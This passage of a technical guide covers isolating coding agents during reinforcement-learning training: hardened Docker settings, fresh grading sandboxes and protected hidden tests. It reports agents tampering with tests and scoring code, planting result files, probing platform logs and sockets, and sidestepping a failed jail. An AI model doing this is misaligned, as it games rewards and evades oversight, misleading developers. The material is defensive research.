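A developer can go further and give the sandbox a mirror that holds a fixed set of packages and has no outbound connection. An ordinary package proxy needs internet access to fetch missing files on request, but the developer fills this mirror in advance and can leave out the project's later releases. This works well for bug repair, where the list of dependencies is short and old, but less well for open-ended tasks, where the agent may reasonably want a package that nobody predicted.

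A package proxy is easier to monitor than most services because its normal use is repetitive. Build programs make short connections and small downloads, and most of their requests succeed. GitLab suggests alerts for connections that stay open, large amounts of outgoing data, repeated requests for packages that don't exist, and any attempt to use an administrative function. The two-hour delay in September is a good reason to have the most serious alerts cut off the sandbox's network automatically, so that containment doesn't depend on someone reading a message in time.

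## Protecting the tests, the grader and the reward

An agent that can't find the fix can still earn a reward by making a wrong patch appear to pass the tests. The grader has to run the patch to test it, so the agent's code still runs after the agent has stopped, often in the same process as the tests. The developer has to decide what that code can access and which of its outputs the grader should rely on.

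### From the last command to the reward

The agent has submitted its patch for the bug in `reader.py`, part of the invented package `tablekit`. The grader is about to run a hidden test file, `test_reader.py`, in the sandbox where the agent worked. At every step, the grader relies on something the agent could have changed.

| Step | What the grader relies on | How the agent could have influenced it |
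|---|---|---|
| Begin grading | A quiet sandbox | A background process is still running |
| Copy in `test_reader.py` | The other files in the test directory | Edited helper files or test data |
| Install what the tests need | Download and installation tools | Replaced tools or altered packages |
| Start pytest | Its configuration files | Settings that skip tests or change their reported results |
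| Import `reader.py` and run the tests | One Python process that holds both | Code that ends the process early or changes how values compare |
| Read the result | An exit code, a log or a result file | A false exit code, printed lines that look like passes, or a result file written in advance |

By 2025, models had already been seen tampering with tests and scoring programs. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, saw a model replace the scoring program with a stub that accepted every submission. ImpossibleBench gave agents tests that contradicted the task description, so they could pass only by cheating. Some did so by editing the tests or redefining when two values count as equal. *Who Grades the Agent?* (Houlamy, Favretto and colleagues, 2026) collects these cases and adds one from Terminal-Bench, where a replaced download tool later installed a test runner that always reported success.

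The last row of the table lists an easily overlooked problem. Zarov and colleagues found a test runner that read the reward from a file the agent could have planted. The grader should delete any such file before the tests start and treat a missing result as a failure. It is better still to keep the reward out of the sandbox and have an outside program compute it.

The audit tool BenchJack reached near-perfect scores on nine of ten popular agent benchmarks without solving their tasks. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (2026), which describes the tool, lists missing isolation between agent and evaluator first among the benchmarks' flaws. Its example is SWE-bench, which relies on test output from a container where the agent's code runs.

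Agents also influence their grades without trying to cheat. Houlamy and colleagues graded the same work with two graders, one that used the original tests and one that ran the tests as the agent had left them. Of the 18 disagreements between the graders, 12 arose because the agent had changed test files to suit its own code or added tests that didn't compile.

*The Verification Horizon* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen team, reports how often agents tampered with tests and evaluation code in a training environment that the developers had already hardened. An automated review found tampering with tests in 3.69% of rollouts and with evaluation code in 8.25%. These rollouts passed less often than average, at 47.3% and 41.5% against 60.0% overall. The hardening may have defeated most of the tampering, or agents may have tampered mainly when they were stuck; the figures don't show which. In about 3.4%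 of all rollouts, agents tampered with the evaluation code and also earned the reward, so training could reinforce the tampering if even some of those passes were false.

In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) trained four small models on programming puzzles for 500 steps. The reward came from an ordinary pytest run that also loaded any files the model submitted, so a model could interfere with its own grading. A second, stricter grader measured the true pass rate but wasn't used in training. When the prompt described three ways to fool pytest, the rewarded pass rate rose for all four models while the true rate stayed near zero. Forbidding the tricks delayed and reduced the cheating but didn't prevent it. The two rates also diverged when the prompt didn't mention the tricks but the models had learned about them from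 documents in earlier training.

### Restoring the tests in the agent's own sandbox

The simplest protection is to overwrite the test files with clean copies once the agent has finished, then run the tests in the same environment. Zhang and colleagues do this for their bug-repair tasks. It undoes any edits the agent made to those files and keeps everything the agent legitimately built or installed. A developer can also restore the configuration files and mount the test tools read-only from outside the sandbox, as the training system *LEGO-RL* (2026) does with its grading toolchain.

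To protect the grader by making files read-only, the developer has to know every file that matters. *BenchShield* (Zheng, Di and colleagues, 2026) studied 178 task packages from three benchmarks, in each of which reviewers had confirmed at least one case of reward hacking. In its analysis, read-only task files would have protected only a third of the packages in which agents could alter something that belonged to the grader. Most of the remaining routes used altered software packages, redirected tools, running services or the submitted work itself.

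In *Sandman*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe the sandbox service that Amazon uses for this kind of training. They tested whether running `git reset` and `git clean` makes a grading sandbox safe to reuse for the next patch. They ran 787 gradings, deliberately planting leftover changes before some of them, and 64 gave wrong outcomes, including all 60 that followed a planted change. The two commands affect only the repository, but the grader also depends on installed packages, system directories and running processes.

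A fuller check compared all of these with a record made when the sandbox started, and it allowed no wrong outcomes. But no agent had worked in that sandbox. During a rollout, many of an agent's commands change its sandbox for legitimate reasons, so it is hard to distinguish tampering from normal work by comparing the sandbox with its starting record.

### Grading in a fresh sandbox

A safer design throws the agent's sandbox away and keeps only its changes to the source code. The grader proceeds in this order:

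1. Extract the patch by comparing the agent's files with the recorded base commit.
2. Remove test files and test-runner configuration from the patch.
3. Start a new sandbox from the same image and check its settings.
4. Apply the patch, then copy in the hidden tests and the original configuration, so that these overwrite anything with the same name.
5. Run the tests, record the result outside and destroy the sandbox.

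Yan and colleagues drop the configuration files in the second step because an earlier agent had used one to bypass tests. *Train What You Deploy* (2026) also describes replaying the agent's changes in a second sandbox. Zhang and colleagues grade their feature-writing tasks in an isolated environment too, so one training run can use both designs.

The agent could have tampered with the tools that extract the patch. Houlamy and colleagues accept this risk and check the extracted patch instead, limiting its size and which directories it may change. A corrupted tool can then only produce changes that the agent could have made anyway. These limits can be too strict, and two of their converted tasks rejected legitimate work because it contained symbolic links.

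Zheng and colleagues estimate that a separate grading environment closes far more routes than any other single measure. For four of the seven kinds of flaw they identified, separation would have closed the routes in 82% to 95% of the affected packages. These four were hidden material the agent could read, grader files it could alter, undeclared files that reached the grader, and rewards read from an untrusted place. The estimates are judgements about recorded routes, and a policy in training might move to the ones that remain.

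Grading in fresh sandboxes adds a modest delay. Yan and colleagues measured a median of 4.1 seconds to create a grading sandbox when the machine already had the image and 17.4 seconds when it had to download it. Waiting for fresh grading sandboxes took 4.5% to 6.8% of each training step, compared with 8% to 11% for running one test suite. Creating sandboxes in advance cut the typical wait from 6.2 seconds to 0.12, but it multiplied reserved processor time by about 2.5 and did not clearly speed up training after the first step. Reusing checked sandboxes cut the number created by 29%, but they sat idle between uses. In replays of recorded workloads, creating each sandbox on demand reserved the least sandbox time.

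Grading in a fresh sandbox also limits what the grader can check. Harbor (2026), the framework behind Terminal-Bench, added separate grading sandboxes in May and warns that they can check only files copied from the agent's container, not the container's full state. This limit hardly matters for bug repair, where the product is a patch, but it rules out tasks whose product is a running server.

For tasks that produce other files, somebody has to list which files to carry over. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) automates this by running the reference solution and recording which files it changes. In a repair task, an agent that fixed the bug in a different file would be wrongly rejected under such a list, so it makes more sense to carry over every source file except the protected ones.

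No unrelated user or process should be able to reach the grading sandbox. In an early version of Amazon's service, an unrelated container on the same cluster could run commands in other sandboxes, and could have changed a grade that way. Every request now needs a token specific to the sandbox.

### What a carried patch can still do

The grader runs the agent's patch inside the fresh sandbox. DeepSWE grades in a separate environment but applies the whole patch first, so any file the agent added is present when the tests start. Removing configuration files from the patch keeps them from affecting the tests. Ordinary source code is harder to handle, because a test has to import `reader.py` to call its code, and the imported code can then end the process or interfere with the comparison.

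The submitted work can also switch off a check that the grader depends on. Zheng and colleagues describe a task in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs, in which the agent's source file disabled part of the proof checker. The grader rebuilt the project in its own environment but still awarded full marks. They also found graders that loaded the agent's output in a file format that can carry executable code, so the agent's code could run during grading. A grader should accept only plain data formats and set its own checking options after applying the patch.

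The pytest tricks don't work on the strict grader that Hu and colleagues used for measurement, because it doesn't use pytest. It calls the function in a separate process and compares the returned value, as text, with the expected one. If the process ends before returning a value, the attempt fails.

Houlamy and colleagues extend this idea to whole benchmarks in a framework called SplitBench. In one of its tasks, the agent must add stepped slices to a small scripting language, so that `"abcdef"[::2]` gives `"ace"`. A small program in the grading sandbox runs the expression and reports the result. A second program outside the sandbox holds the expected value, compares it with the result and decides the grade. Code that takes over the entire grading sandbox can report any result, but it still has to produce `"ace"`, which isn't stored anywhere in the sandbox. Each group of tests also runs in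 its own copy of the sandbox, because in one Terminal-Bench task the first half of a test could replace the program that the second half was about to check.

AI agents converted 180 of 202 existing tasks to this design. The original graders accepted 230 of 429 prepared attacks, and the converted ones accepted none. The team admitted a conversion only if it rejected its attacks, so a later trial provides better evidence. In that trial, an attacking agent that could read all the grading code, but not the expected answers, completed 168 attempts, and SplitBench rejected 126. Of the 42 that got through, 33 exploited tests too weak to reject a wrong solution, which no grading arrangement can fix. Five relied on answers already public, three faked the required behaviour and one exposed a mistake in a conversion. For comparison, Houlamy and colleagues cite a 63% success rate for the strongest attacker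 against separate, repeatedly hardened graders that still decided the result where the agent's code ran.

| | Same sandbox, tests restored | Fresh sandbox, patch only | Fresh sandbox, answers compared outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added cost | Copying a few files | Seconds per rollout and a second sandbox | The same, plus rewriting each task's tests |
| Also stops | Edited tests | Background processes, replaced tools, altered packages, planted files | False reports of success |
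| Still open | Everything the developer didn't restore | Whatever the patch does while the tests run | Faked behaviour; weak tests |

Conversion cost about $3,000 for the 180 tasks, or roughly $17 each, so a training set of 10,000 would cost about $170,000 at the same rate. Houlamy and colleagues saved effort on most DeepSWE tasks by leaving the pass-to-pass tests to the original test runner. A patch could therefore still hide damage to existing features, but it couldn't fake the new feature that way. The same compromise suits training, where a fresh sandbox with a filtered patch is a sensible minimum for every repair task. Outside comparison is worth adding first to the fail-to-pass tests, since a wrong patch has to get past those to earn any reward.

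### When the hidden tests enter

Hidden tests should reach a sandbox only after the agent has submitted. Zarov and colleagues found several environments that had mounted the tests from the start, in places the agent could find. Those environments now copy the tests into a randomly named directory at submission and delete them after grading.

Adding the tests only at grading time keeps the agent from reading them while it works. The directory gets a random name so that a file or process left behind can't use a known location to find them. Deleting the tests afterwards matters in environments that let the agent continue after a failed submission. These steps don't fully protect the tests in a shared sandbox, because the submitted code runs while the tests are present and could save a copy elsewhere. If grading happens in a fresh sandbox that the grader then destroys, the copy is destroyed too.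 The tests can also go in their usual directory, where many of them need to be to find their data files.

Reference answers can stay out of the sandbox entirely. The tests have to be near the agent's code because they call it, but the grader can compare a result with the correct answer anywhere. Zarov and colleagues therefore keep reference answers on the environment server, the program outside the sandbox that sets tasks and issues rewards. Grading a bug repair doesn't use the reference fix, so no grading sandbox should contain it.

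### Checking the agent's sandbox from outside

Some tasks can't easily move to a fresh sandbox. In many of the *Avalon-M1* environments, agents write a whole program, such as a compiler or a database, and build it with tools in a sandbox where the agents have a root shell, so Zarov and colleagues need to know whether the agents have altered or replaced those tools.

Their server fetches a list of the build tools and the graded input files and compares it with a list made during setup, using each file's *change time*. The Linux kernel sets this timestamp from the system clock whenever the file's contents or attributes change. Linux also keeps a *modification time*, which records when the contents last changed, but a program can set it to any value. If an agent replaces the compiler at 14:20 and resets its modification time to 09:00, the change time still reads 14:20 or later. The agent could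 backdate the change time only by moving the clock, which the agents' root account has no permission to do.

When the server finds a mismatch, it measures again before blocking anything, in case the first reading was wrong. It also repeats the comparison after grading and before giving credit, to catch any changes the submitted program made while it ran. The server makes a new comparison at every call instead of storing the verdict, so one false alarm doesn't block the rest of the session.

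The check has a known gap because programs inside the sandbox produce the list, and an agent could replace them with versions that hide its changes. Replacing one program would show up, because the list covers the directories that hold these programs, but replacing several in a coordinated way might not. The team hasn't seen this happen. A log of every command, kept outside the sandbox, would reveal the writes to system directories.

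Zarov and colleagues considered simpler designs and rejected them:

- **Isolation at run time alone.** A restricted account or a separate grading sandbox limits what a program can do but not what it contains. A program with a table of answers built into it runs perfectly well in isolation.
- **Building and grading on the environment server.** Tampering in the sandbox would no longer matter, but the agent's code would run beside the reference answers, with network access, on a machine that every session shares.
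- **Verifying the checking tools first.** The program that computes their fingerprints is in the same sandbox, so the argument is circular. Uploading a clean checker doesn't help, because the agent controls the shell that starts it and can put the original files back while it runs.

The first objection also applies to fresh grading sandboxes, but it is less serious for repository repair because the agent submits readable source code and the grader builds it.

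### What feedback may reveal

Besides helpful messages, the 60 *Avalon-M1* environments that leaked reference answers also did so through other channels. Some programs passed the model a complete result object, including fields intended only for the developers, and others showed the agent an internal error message so that it could try again. SWE-rebench V2 returned the name and status of each hidden test after every failed submission. A name such as `test_quoted_field_with_newline` reveals which case to handle, so the agent can write special code for that case without finding the underlying bug.

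The remedy was to report only whether the submission was correct, its score and the number of tests passed. This makes the agent's work harder. If 48 of 49 tests pass, the agent can tell that it is close but not what is wrong, because it doesn't see the error message a developer would want.

A two-stage grader can restore much of that help. Before the hidden tests arrive, it builds the project, runs the tests the agent can already see, and returns the full output. It then runs the hidden tests and returns only the count. For internal errors, the grader should return a fixed message and write the details to a log that the agent can't read. If the agent may submit many times, even the count reveals information about the hidden tests, because the agent can change one thing at a time and see how the count changes. SplitBench returns nothing to the agent, which is also the right choice for a repair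 task with a single submission.

### When a protection fails

Graders sometimes run programs without protection when the sandbox fails. In one environment, agents had to write a Redis database server in Rust, and the grader was supposed to run each program in a jail, which limits access to the rest of the system. The jail had never worked because its software failed when started as root. The grader silently ran the programs as root instead, with access to the whole filesystem, and one agent's Rust program just started a server written in Python.

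When the jail fails, the grader built by Zarov and colleagues records the failure in the result's metadata and carries on, relying on checks made when the program is built. They rejected raising an error because the agent could then break the jail on purpose and turn every grade into an error, which aborts the session. In the earlier group of eight rollouts with two successes, each failure has an advantage of −0.25. If the trainer discards rollouts that end in an error, a failing agent that provokes one gets zero instead. Training wouldn't reward the error directly, but it would discourage every other way of failing. If the trainer retries those rollouts, the agent gets another chance to pass.

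Scoring every fault as zero causes the opposite problem. Suppose three of the eight rollouts have correct patches, but a machine fault gives one of them a zero. That patch's advantage is then −0.25 instead of +0.625, so the update makes a correct repair less likely. Random faults would only add noise, but Zarov and colleagues point out that false zeros correlate with behaviour. If memory runs out mainly when an agent adds thorough tests, for instance, training discourages thorough tests.

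The grading environment can cause a correct fix to fail. Yan and colleagues graded the reference fixes for SWE-bench Verified under different conditions, and the verdict on 15 of the 500 tasks depended on settings such as network access or processor limits. The proportion was 4.8% in SWE-Gym, a training collection, where 22 tasks from one project ran out of memory at 8 gigabytes but passed at 16. A patch can also fail to apply. In a trial of 640 gradings, 165 patches applied only after the grader undid edits that came with the image. Without that step, about a quarter of the grades would have been zeros regardless of the quality of the fix.

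How to score a fault should depend on whether the agent could have caused it. Houlamy and colleagues count a crash, a timeout or malformed output inside the grading sandbox as a failed test, because the agent's code controls everything there. If the container system fails, the attempt is invalid and gets no grade. Zhang and colleagues exclude invalid rollouts from both the group average and the update, so that one broken machine doesn't inflate the advantages of the other rollouts.

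| Fault | Treatment |
|---|---|
| The sandbox doesn't start, or its settings are wrong before the patch arrives | Retry, then discard the rollout |
| The patch doesn't apply | Undo the image's own edits and retry, then score zero |
| The tests crash, hang or return nonsense after the patch arrives | Score zero |
| The same fault occurs with the reference fix | Withdraw the task and correct its limits |

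A fresh grading sandbox makes this rule much easier to apply. Amazon's service checks the network, memory, processor limits and user account before grading begins. The agent can't have caused a fault found at that point, because nothing it wrote has entered the sandbox yet.

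## Limiting what processes in the sandbox can do

The agent's commands need enough permissions to build the project and run its tests. Any further permissions may let the agent read the platform's files, replace tools that grading depends on, or interfere with other rollouts on the same machine.

The operating system has to enforce these limits. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* explains that a filter on the agent's commands has no control over a program once a command has started it. The kernel, the core of the operating system, handles every request for a file, a process or a network connection, whichever program makes it.

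### What each control denies

Suppose the program that runs the agent's commands keeps a log owned by root, the administrator account, and the log contains part of the reference fix. Several Linux controls might keep the agent from reading it.

The simplest way to limit a process is to run it under an ordinary user account. Every process runs under a user ID, and the kernel checks that ID against a file's permissions before opening the file, so an ordinary account can't open a file that only root may read. This doesn't help if the agent runs as root, because privileged processes bypass all of the kernel's permission checks, according to *capabilities(7)*, a page of the Linux manual.

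Linux also divides root's power into capabilities, which a developer can remove individually. One lets a process ignore file permissions, and another, CAP_SETUID, lets it take on any user's ID. CAP_SYS_ADMIN is much broader and permits many things, including mounting filesystems and changing the machine's name, according to Debian's copy of the manual. Docker keeps 14 capabilities by default, according to *BEACON* (2025), a paper on generating tighter settings automatically. Removing all 14 from a root process wouldn't protect the log, because root owns the file and the agent could open it as the owner. A developer should therefore run the agent under a non-root account as well as drop the capabilities.

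A *namespace* gives a group of processes its own view of part of the system. A mount namespace gives the sandbox a separate tree of files, so the agent can't open a log outside that tree. But a namespace can't hide the log if the program that writes it also runs inside the sandbox. Other namespaces separate the process list and the network. A user namespace maps root inside the sandbox to an ordinary account outside, so a process that escapes has few rights on the host.

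*Mandatory access control* can protect the log even then. In systems such as AppArmor and SELinux, the administrator writes rules about particular files and sockets (channels between programs), and the rules apply to root too.

A *system-call filter*, called seccomp on Linux, restricts which kinds of request a program can make to the kernel. It protects the kernel by preventing an agent from exploiting flaws in the blocked calls. It can't protect the log, because reading a log takes the same system calls as reading source code. Docker's default filter blocks about 44 of more than 300 calls, and Docker describes it as moderately protective and compatible with most applications.

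None of these controls stops a process from using up the machine's memory. Linux limits memory, processor time and the number of processes through *control groups*.

### One configuration, setting by setting

The command below starts a sandbox for `tablekit`, the invented Python package. The image holds the repository in `/testbed`, which user 1000 owns. A program outside the sandbox then runs the agent's commands with `docker exec`.

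```
docker run --detach --rm --init \
  --user 1000:1000 \
  --cap-drop ALL \
  --security-opt no-new-privileges \
  --read-only \
  --mount type=volume,dst=/testbed \
  --tmpfs /tmp:exec,size=2g \
  --env HOME=/tmp \
  --pids-limit 512 \
  --memory 16g --memory-swap 16g --cpus 4 \
  --network none \
  tablekit-sandbox sleep infinity
```

| Setting | What it denies the agent | What it may break |
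|---|---|---|
| `--user` | Changing system tools; reading root's private files | Installing system packages; Git, if another account owns the repository |
| `--cap-drop ALL` | Root's special powers, even for a program that becomes root | Tests that mount a filesystem or change a file's owner |
| `no-new-privileges` | Gaining rights by starting a program that has more | `sudo` and `su` |
| `--read-only` | Writing outside `/testbed` and `/tmp` | Installing into the system's Python; tools that write to their own directories |
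| `--pids-limit` | Starting processes without end | Highly parallel builds, because every thread counts |
| `--memory`, `--cpus` | Taking resources from other rollouts | Large builds and slow tests |
| `--network none` | All outside connections | Downloads; tests that contact websites |
| Default system-call filter (no flag needed) | Rarely used kernel functions | The `perf` profiler; browsers that set up their own sandbox |

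Test results can depend on which account runs the tests. Some tests check that a program reports a permission error, and root usually doesn't get one. The developer should therefore validate the reference fix under the account the grader will use.

An ordinary account starts with no capabilities, but a process could gain them by starting a program that runs as root. `--cap-drop ALL` removes capabilities from the set that the process could gain this way. `no-new-privileges` blocks the same route separately, which helps if somebody later changes one of the settings.

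NVIDIA considers it mandatory to block writes outside the workspace, partly because shells and other tools automatically run certain files in the home directory. But some programs expect to write to their own installation. Huang and colleagues give the example of Python, which saves bytecode beside its modules. Python works without the saved bytecode, but other tools may stop. If the task allows new packages, the builder can put the project's Python environment in a second writable volume.

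Docker creates the `/testbed` volume for this one container, fills it from the image, and deletes it afterwards because of `--rm`. A named volume would remain and could carry one rollout's solution into the next.

The right memory limit depends on the project. DeepSeek's example sandbox has 4 gigabytes and four processor cores, while Pasiunaite and colleagues allow 24 gigabytes for dependency upgrades. Too low a limit can make a correct fix fail, so it is best to measure how much memory the reference fix needs and set the limit somewhat higher. In this configuration `/tmp` is stored in memory, so files there count towards the 16-gigabyte limit. The `--init` option adds a small first process that clears away finished processes, which would otherwise count towards the limit of 512 processes.

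Processor time is easier to share. About 90% of DeepSeek's sandboxes used, on average, no more than 5% of the processor capacity they had requested, because an agent spends most of its time waiting for the model. A platform can therefore allocate far more processor time to its sandboxes in total than the machine has.

The command leaves output, disk space and time unlimited. One DeepSeek agent ran `yes`, a program that prints the same line forever, and the platform's record of the output grew to tens of gigabytes. The program that runs the agent's commands can prevent this by keeping only the beginning and end of long output. The agent then loses the middle of a long test log unless it saves the log to a file. Limiting the volume's size requires a quota on the host's filesystem. DeepSeek's example stops a sandbox after 300 seconds without activity. An inactivity limit must be longer than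 the model's slowest reply, or it will end healthy rollouts.

### What to leave out of the configuration

The command mounts no host directories and doesn't give the sandbox Docker's control socket. A process that can use this socket can start another container with any rights, including access to the host's files, and so bypass the other restrictions.

*A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (2026) describes how configuration can expose the Docker socket to a sandbox. OpenClaw runs agents in Docker containers, and it would mount the socket if its settings included that mount, without checking whether it was safe. Mounting a parent directory such as `/run` also exposes the socket. The repaired version blocks mounts of the socket and six system directories, including `/etc` and `/proc`. A repair task doesn't need any host directories, so a training platform can block them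 all.

Without access to the host's Docker socket, tests that start their own containers fail. DeepSeek runs tasks with such tests in small virtual machines, each with its own Docker engine, so the agent never controls the host's engine.

The command also omits `--privileged`, a flag that would cancel several of its protections. *AI Code Sandboxes* (Andronchik and Lokhmakov, 2026) compared five sandbox products and found that one, Daytona, always started its containers with this flag. The flag switched off Docker's system-call filter and AppArmor profile, and users couldn't restore them without changing Daytona's source code. Daytona also gave users no way to limit the number of processes.

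### Agents that probed the platform, and accidents

In DeepSeek's sandboxes, the program that executes commands runs alongside the agent. Agents searched its logs for answers and sent forged requests to its sockets. Some also tried to replace the shell it used, which could have let them add commands to later sessions.

Huang and colleagues responded with AppArmor rules that control which files the agents' processes can read or write and which sockets they can use. The rules had to apply to root because DeepSeek's sandboxes can start the agent as root. One agent then tried to reach a protected file through a low-level filesystem operation, which corrupted the filesystem's records and forced it to shut down. It is safer to keep sensitive files out of the sandbox, for example by having the command program send its log outside and keep no copy.

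Even an ordinary command can crash the kernel. One agent searched every file on the system for a piece of text, and the search triggered a kernel bug when it read a special kernel file. Linux normally lets only root read that file, so an unprivileged account would have prevented this crash. In a security task, another agent crashed its own kernel by running attack commands in its own container instead of sending them to the target machine.

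Ordinary containers on one machine share a kernel, so a kernel crash ends every rollout there, not just the one that caused it. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their access rules are not a general defence against kernel bugs. DeepSeek limits the damage by running its containers inside virtual machines, so a crash stops the containers in one virtual machine but not the physical host. The platform also keeps different users' sandboxes apart, which means fewer fit on each machine.

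### Choosing how much of the kernel to share

The lightest design, *SWE-MiniSandbox* (Yuan, Wu and colleagues, 2026), doesn't use containers. It gives each task a private directory and uses `chroot`, a Linux command that makes a process treat that directory as the top of the filesystem. `chroot` alone hides the files outside the directory but doesn't reliably confine a process running as root. SWE-MiniSandbox also gives each task its own mount namespace, so that one task's mounts don't affect another's.

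Preparing a sandbox took about 24 seconds, against 89 for a container, and the stored environments for the SWE-smith tasks took up about 5% as much space. Models trained in the two setups reached similar scores. The speed advantage depended on how many sandboxes shared a machine:

| Sandboxes and machines | Preparation, MiniSandbox | Preparation, Docker | Whole rollout, MiniSandbox | Whole rollout, Docker |
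|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 on one | 11 s | 67 s | 228 s | 350 s |
| 128 on one | 20 s | 87 s | 236 s | 361 s |
| 256 on one | 116 s | 124 s | 551 s | 431 s |
| 256 on two | 21 s | 114 s | 259 s | 416 s |

When 256 sandboxes ran on one machine, competition for the disk and processor removed nearly all of their speed advantage over Docker in preparation, and whole rollouts became slower than with Docker.

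The weaker isolation is a more serious drawback for reinforcement learning. The design shares one Python installation among tasks and mounts some of the host's directories, including `/root`, in each sandbox. Unless the developer makes these read-only, one rollout could alter tools or leave files for another. Yuan and colleagues say their system is less suitable for untrusted code, and the code a policy writes during training is untrusted.

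Developers can also speed up containers without weakening their isolation. Much of the delay at DeepSeek came from downloading and unpacking images. Huang and colleagues tested a system that fetches files only when a sandbox reads them. A batch of 8,192 containers finished in about 35 minutes with this system, compared with more than an hour when each machine downloaded whole images first.

Two stronger designs keep the agent from calling the host's kernel directly. gVisor is a program that acts as the sandbox's kernel. It handles most system calls itself and makes only a limited set of calls to the host. A *microVM* is a small virtual machine with its own Linux kernel. DeepSeek uses Firecracker, a program for running microVMs.

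Andronchik and Lokhmakov tested how well each design hides the host by reading 28 pieces of system information inside each product and counting those that revealed the host's real details. A dash in the table means none of these studies measured the item.

| Sandbox | Kernel | Start-up | Density | Compatibility | Host details revealed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `chroot` and mount namespace | Shared with the host | About 24 s | Slows sharply between 128 and 256 per machine | Linux only; suits ordinary Python projects | – |
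| Ordinary container | Shared with the host or its virtual machine | About 89 s in the same test | At least 3,200 per machine at DeepSeek | Most Linux software | 10 of 28 |
| gVisor | A program that imitates Linux | – | – | Some system calls and devices missing | 2 of 28 |
| MicroVM | Its own Linux kernel | Slower than a container at DeepSeek | At least 800 per machine at DeepSeek | Nearly all Linux software, including Docker | 0, 0 and 1 of 28 in three products |

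The container revealed the host's kernel version and the serial numbers of its disks, among other details. A kernel version shows which known flaws might be exploitable, and a serial number identifies the machine. An agent needs none of these details to fix a bug. Both the container and gVisor showed the host's full 64 gigabytes of memory. A build tool that bases its number of parallel jobs on that figure may exceed the sandbox's memory limit and fail.

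A shared kernel also exposes the host to more flaws. In the two years to May 2026, researchers and vendors published about 3,500 security flaws in the Linux kernel and 11 in the five sandbox engines combined. An agent in an ordinary container may be able to use any kernel flaw that an unprivileged program can reach. An agent in a microVM would also need a flaw in the software that runs the virtual machine. Firecracker had two such flaws in 2026 that could let a program affect the host. gVisor had three published flaws over the two-year period, none of which allowed an escape.

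Separate kernels don't make every product safe. One of the microVM products was using a version of its virtual-machine software that was more than 471 days old and lacked fixes for two serious flaws. Another had no published flaws, but this is weak evidence of safety because it had no public programme of automated testing to find them.

DeepSeek still uses containers for most repository work, partly because a machine can hold more of them. Its machines have run four times as many containers as microVMs. Part of the difference comes from memory, because each microVM can keep its own copy of files the host has already loaded. Letting microVMs share one copy cut peak memory use by 40% in DeepSeek's tests.

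For repository repair, containers inside a virtual machine are a reasonable default because the agent stays off the physical host even after a crash or container escape. gVisor is a good alternative if the project's build and tests run correctly on it. MicroVMs are worth their extra memory for security tasks and for projects that need Docker. NVIDIA also recommends separating the sandbox's kernel from the host's.

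### Denying root or granting it

Pasiunaite and colleagues run their agents under an ordinary account without root access. The dependencies are already installed, and the agent can write only to the repository and a scratch directory. This protects the host and also prevents the agent from replacing the compiler or the test runner. The checks afterwards run as root in a fresh container.

The drawback is that the builder has to predict what the agent will need. If a build requires a missing system library, the agent can't install it, even from an approved package server.

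Zarov and colleagues give the agent root inside gVisor, but with only four capabilities: changing a file's owner, overriding file permissions, setting user IDs, and setting group IDs. Package installers routinely use these capabilities, so the agent can install software much as it would on an ordinary machine. It can't trace other programs, stop another user's processes, or use `chroot`.

This arrangement protects the host and the platform but not the contents of the sandbox, so Zarov and colleagues check the build tools from outside it.

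In an environment built around a hacking competition, agents probed the platform in 23 of 146 sessions but did not get past the boundary. The team also noticed that environment variables revealed the names of internal services. A repair task doesn't need those names or any passwords, so the platform should pass only a short, fixed list of variables into the sandbox.

DeepSeek's approach lies between these two: it gives processes root inside a container and uses AppArmor rules to restrict access to the platform's files. This can't easily be combined with gVisor, because gVisor discards the AppArmor profile that Docker passes to it.

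Denying root is better for most bug-fixing tasks because the developer can install an old project's dependencies in advance. Granting root makes more sense when the agent has to assemble a whole system and nobody can list the packages beforehand. Even without root, the agent can edit test settings in the repository, so both approaches need the protected grading described earlier.

### How one sandbox disabled another

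Two layers of isolation can conflict, as they did when the jail failed in the Redis environment. The grader used Bubblewrap, a program that builds a small sandbox out of namespaces. Bubblewrap needs privileges to set up a sandbox, but the outer sandbox had removed most of root's capabilities.

A second oversight let the supposed Rust server start a Python server. The builders had intended the image to contain no Python, but an interpreter remained in a directory outside the normal search path.

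To show that a program was written in Rust, Zarov and colleagues now check the source and the finished program for ways of starting other software, instead of relying on the jail. The image build also fails if any file in it is a Python executable. It checks file contents, so renaming the executable doesn't help. For a similar set of tasks in OCaml, the submitted program runs under an ordinary account in a jail that doesn't need root.

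A jail that works on a developer's computer may fail inside a hardened sandbox. The developer should test it in that sandbox, under the account the grader uses, by running a program that tries to open a file the jail is supposed to hide.

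## What isolation costs in realism and useful tools

A programmer who fixes a bug at work can install packages, read documentation, look inside other people's libraries and search the web. A sandbox that hides the published fix removes some or all of these options, so an agent may train for a narrower job than the one it will later do. For repairing old bugs, the measured drawbacks are small and most of the lost tools are easy to replace. The drawbacks are probably larger, though less well measured, for tasks that involve finding information.

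### What isolation removes

| What a developer uses | Cheapest substitute | What the substitute loses |
|---|---|---|
| Package installation | Dependencies installed in the image | Packages that nobody predicted; practice in choosing and installing them |
| Documentation | The project's own manual and the help text in installed packages | Tutorials, migration guides and answers to other people's questions |
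| Source code of dependencies | The installed copies, or source archives of the same versions | Each library's history, and often its tests |
| `git blame` and `git log` | History pruned to the base commit | Branches that began after the base commit or were still unmerged |
| Issue discussions | The issue text, plus comments from before the base commit | Later clarifications; the chance to ask a question |
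| Web search | A local search tool over saved pages | New pages, and any page that nobody saved |

The help text in an installed package can be better than live documentation because it matches the version the project uses, while live documentation usually describes the newest release. Adams and colleagues did not want to discourage legitimate uses such as reading a dependency's source on GitHub, and local copies cover most of that need. Python, Go and Rust packages normally include their source, but Java libraries usually arrive as bytecode, so the image builder has to add their source archives.

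Issue discussions need more care because someone may have proposed the fix in a comment long before the maintainers merged it. GitHub also lets people edit old comments, so a page saved today can contain newer text under an old date. The content search that finds copies of the fix in an image also works on saved comments.

### The case for an open network

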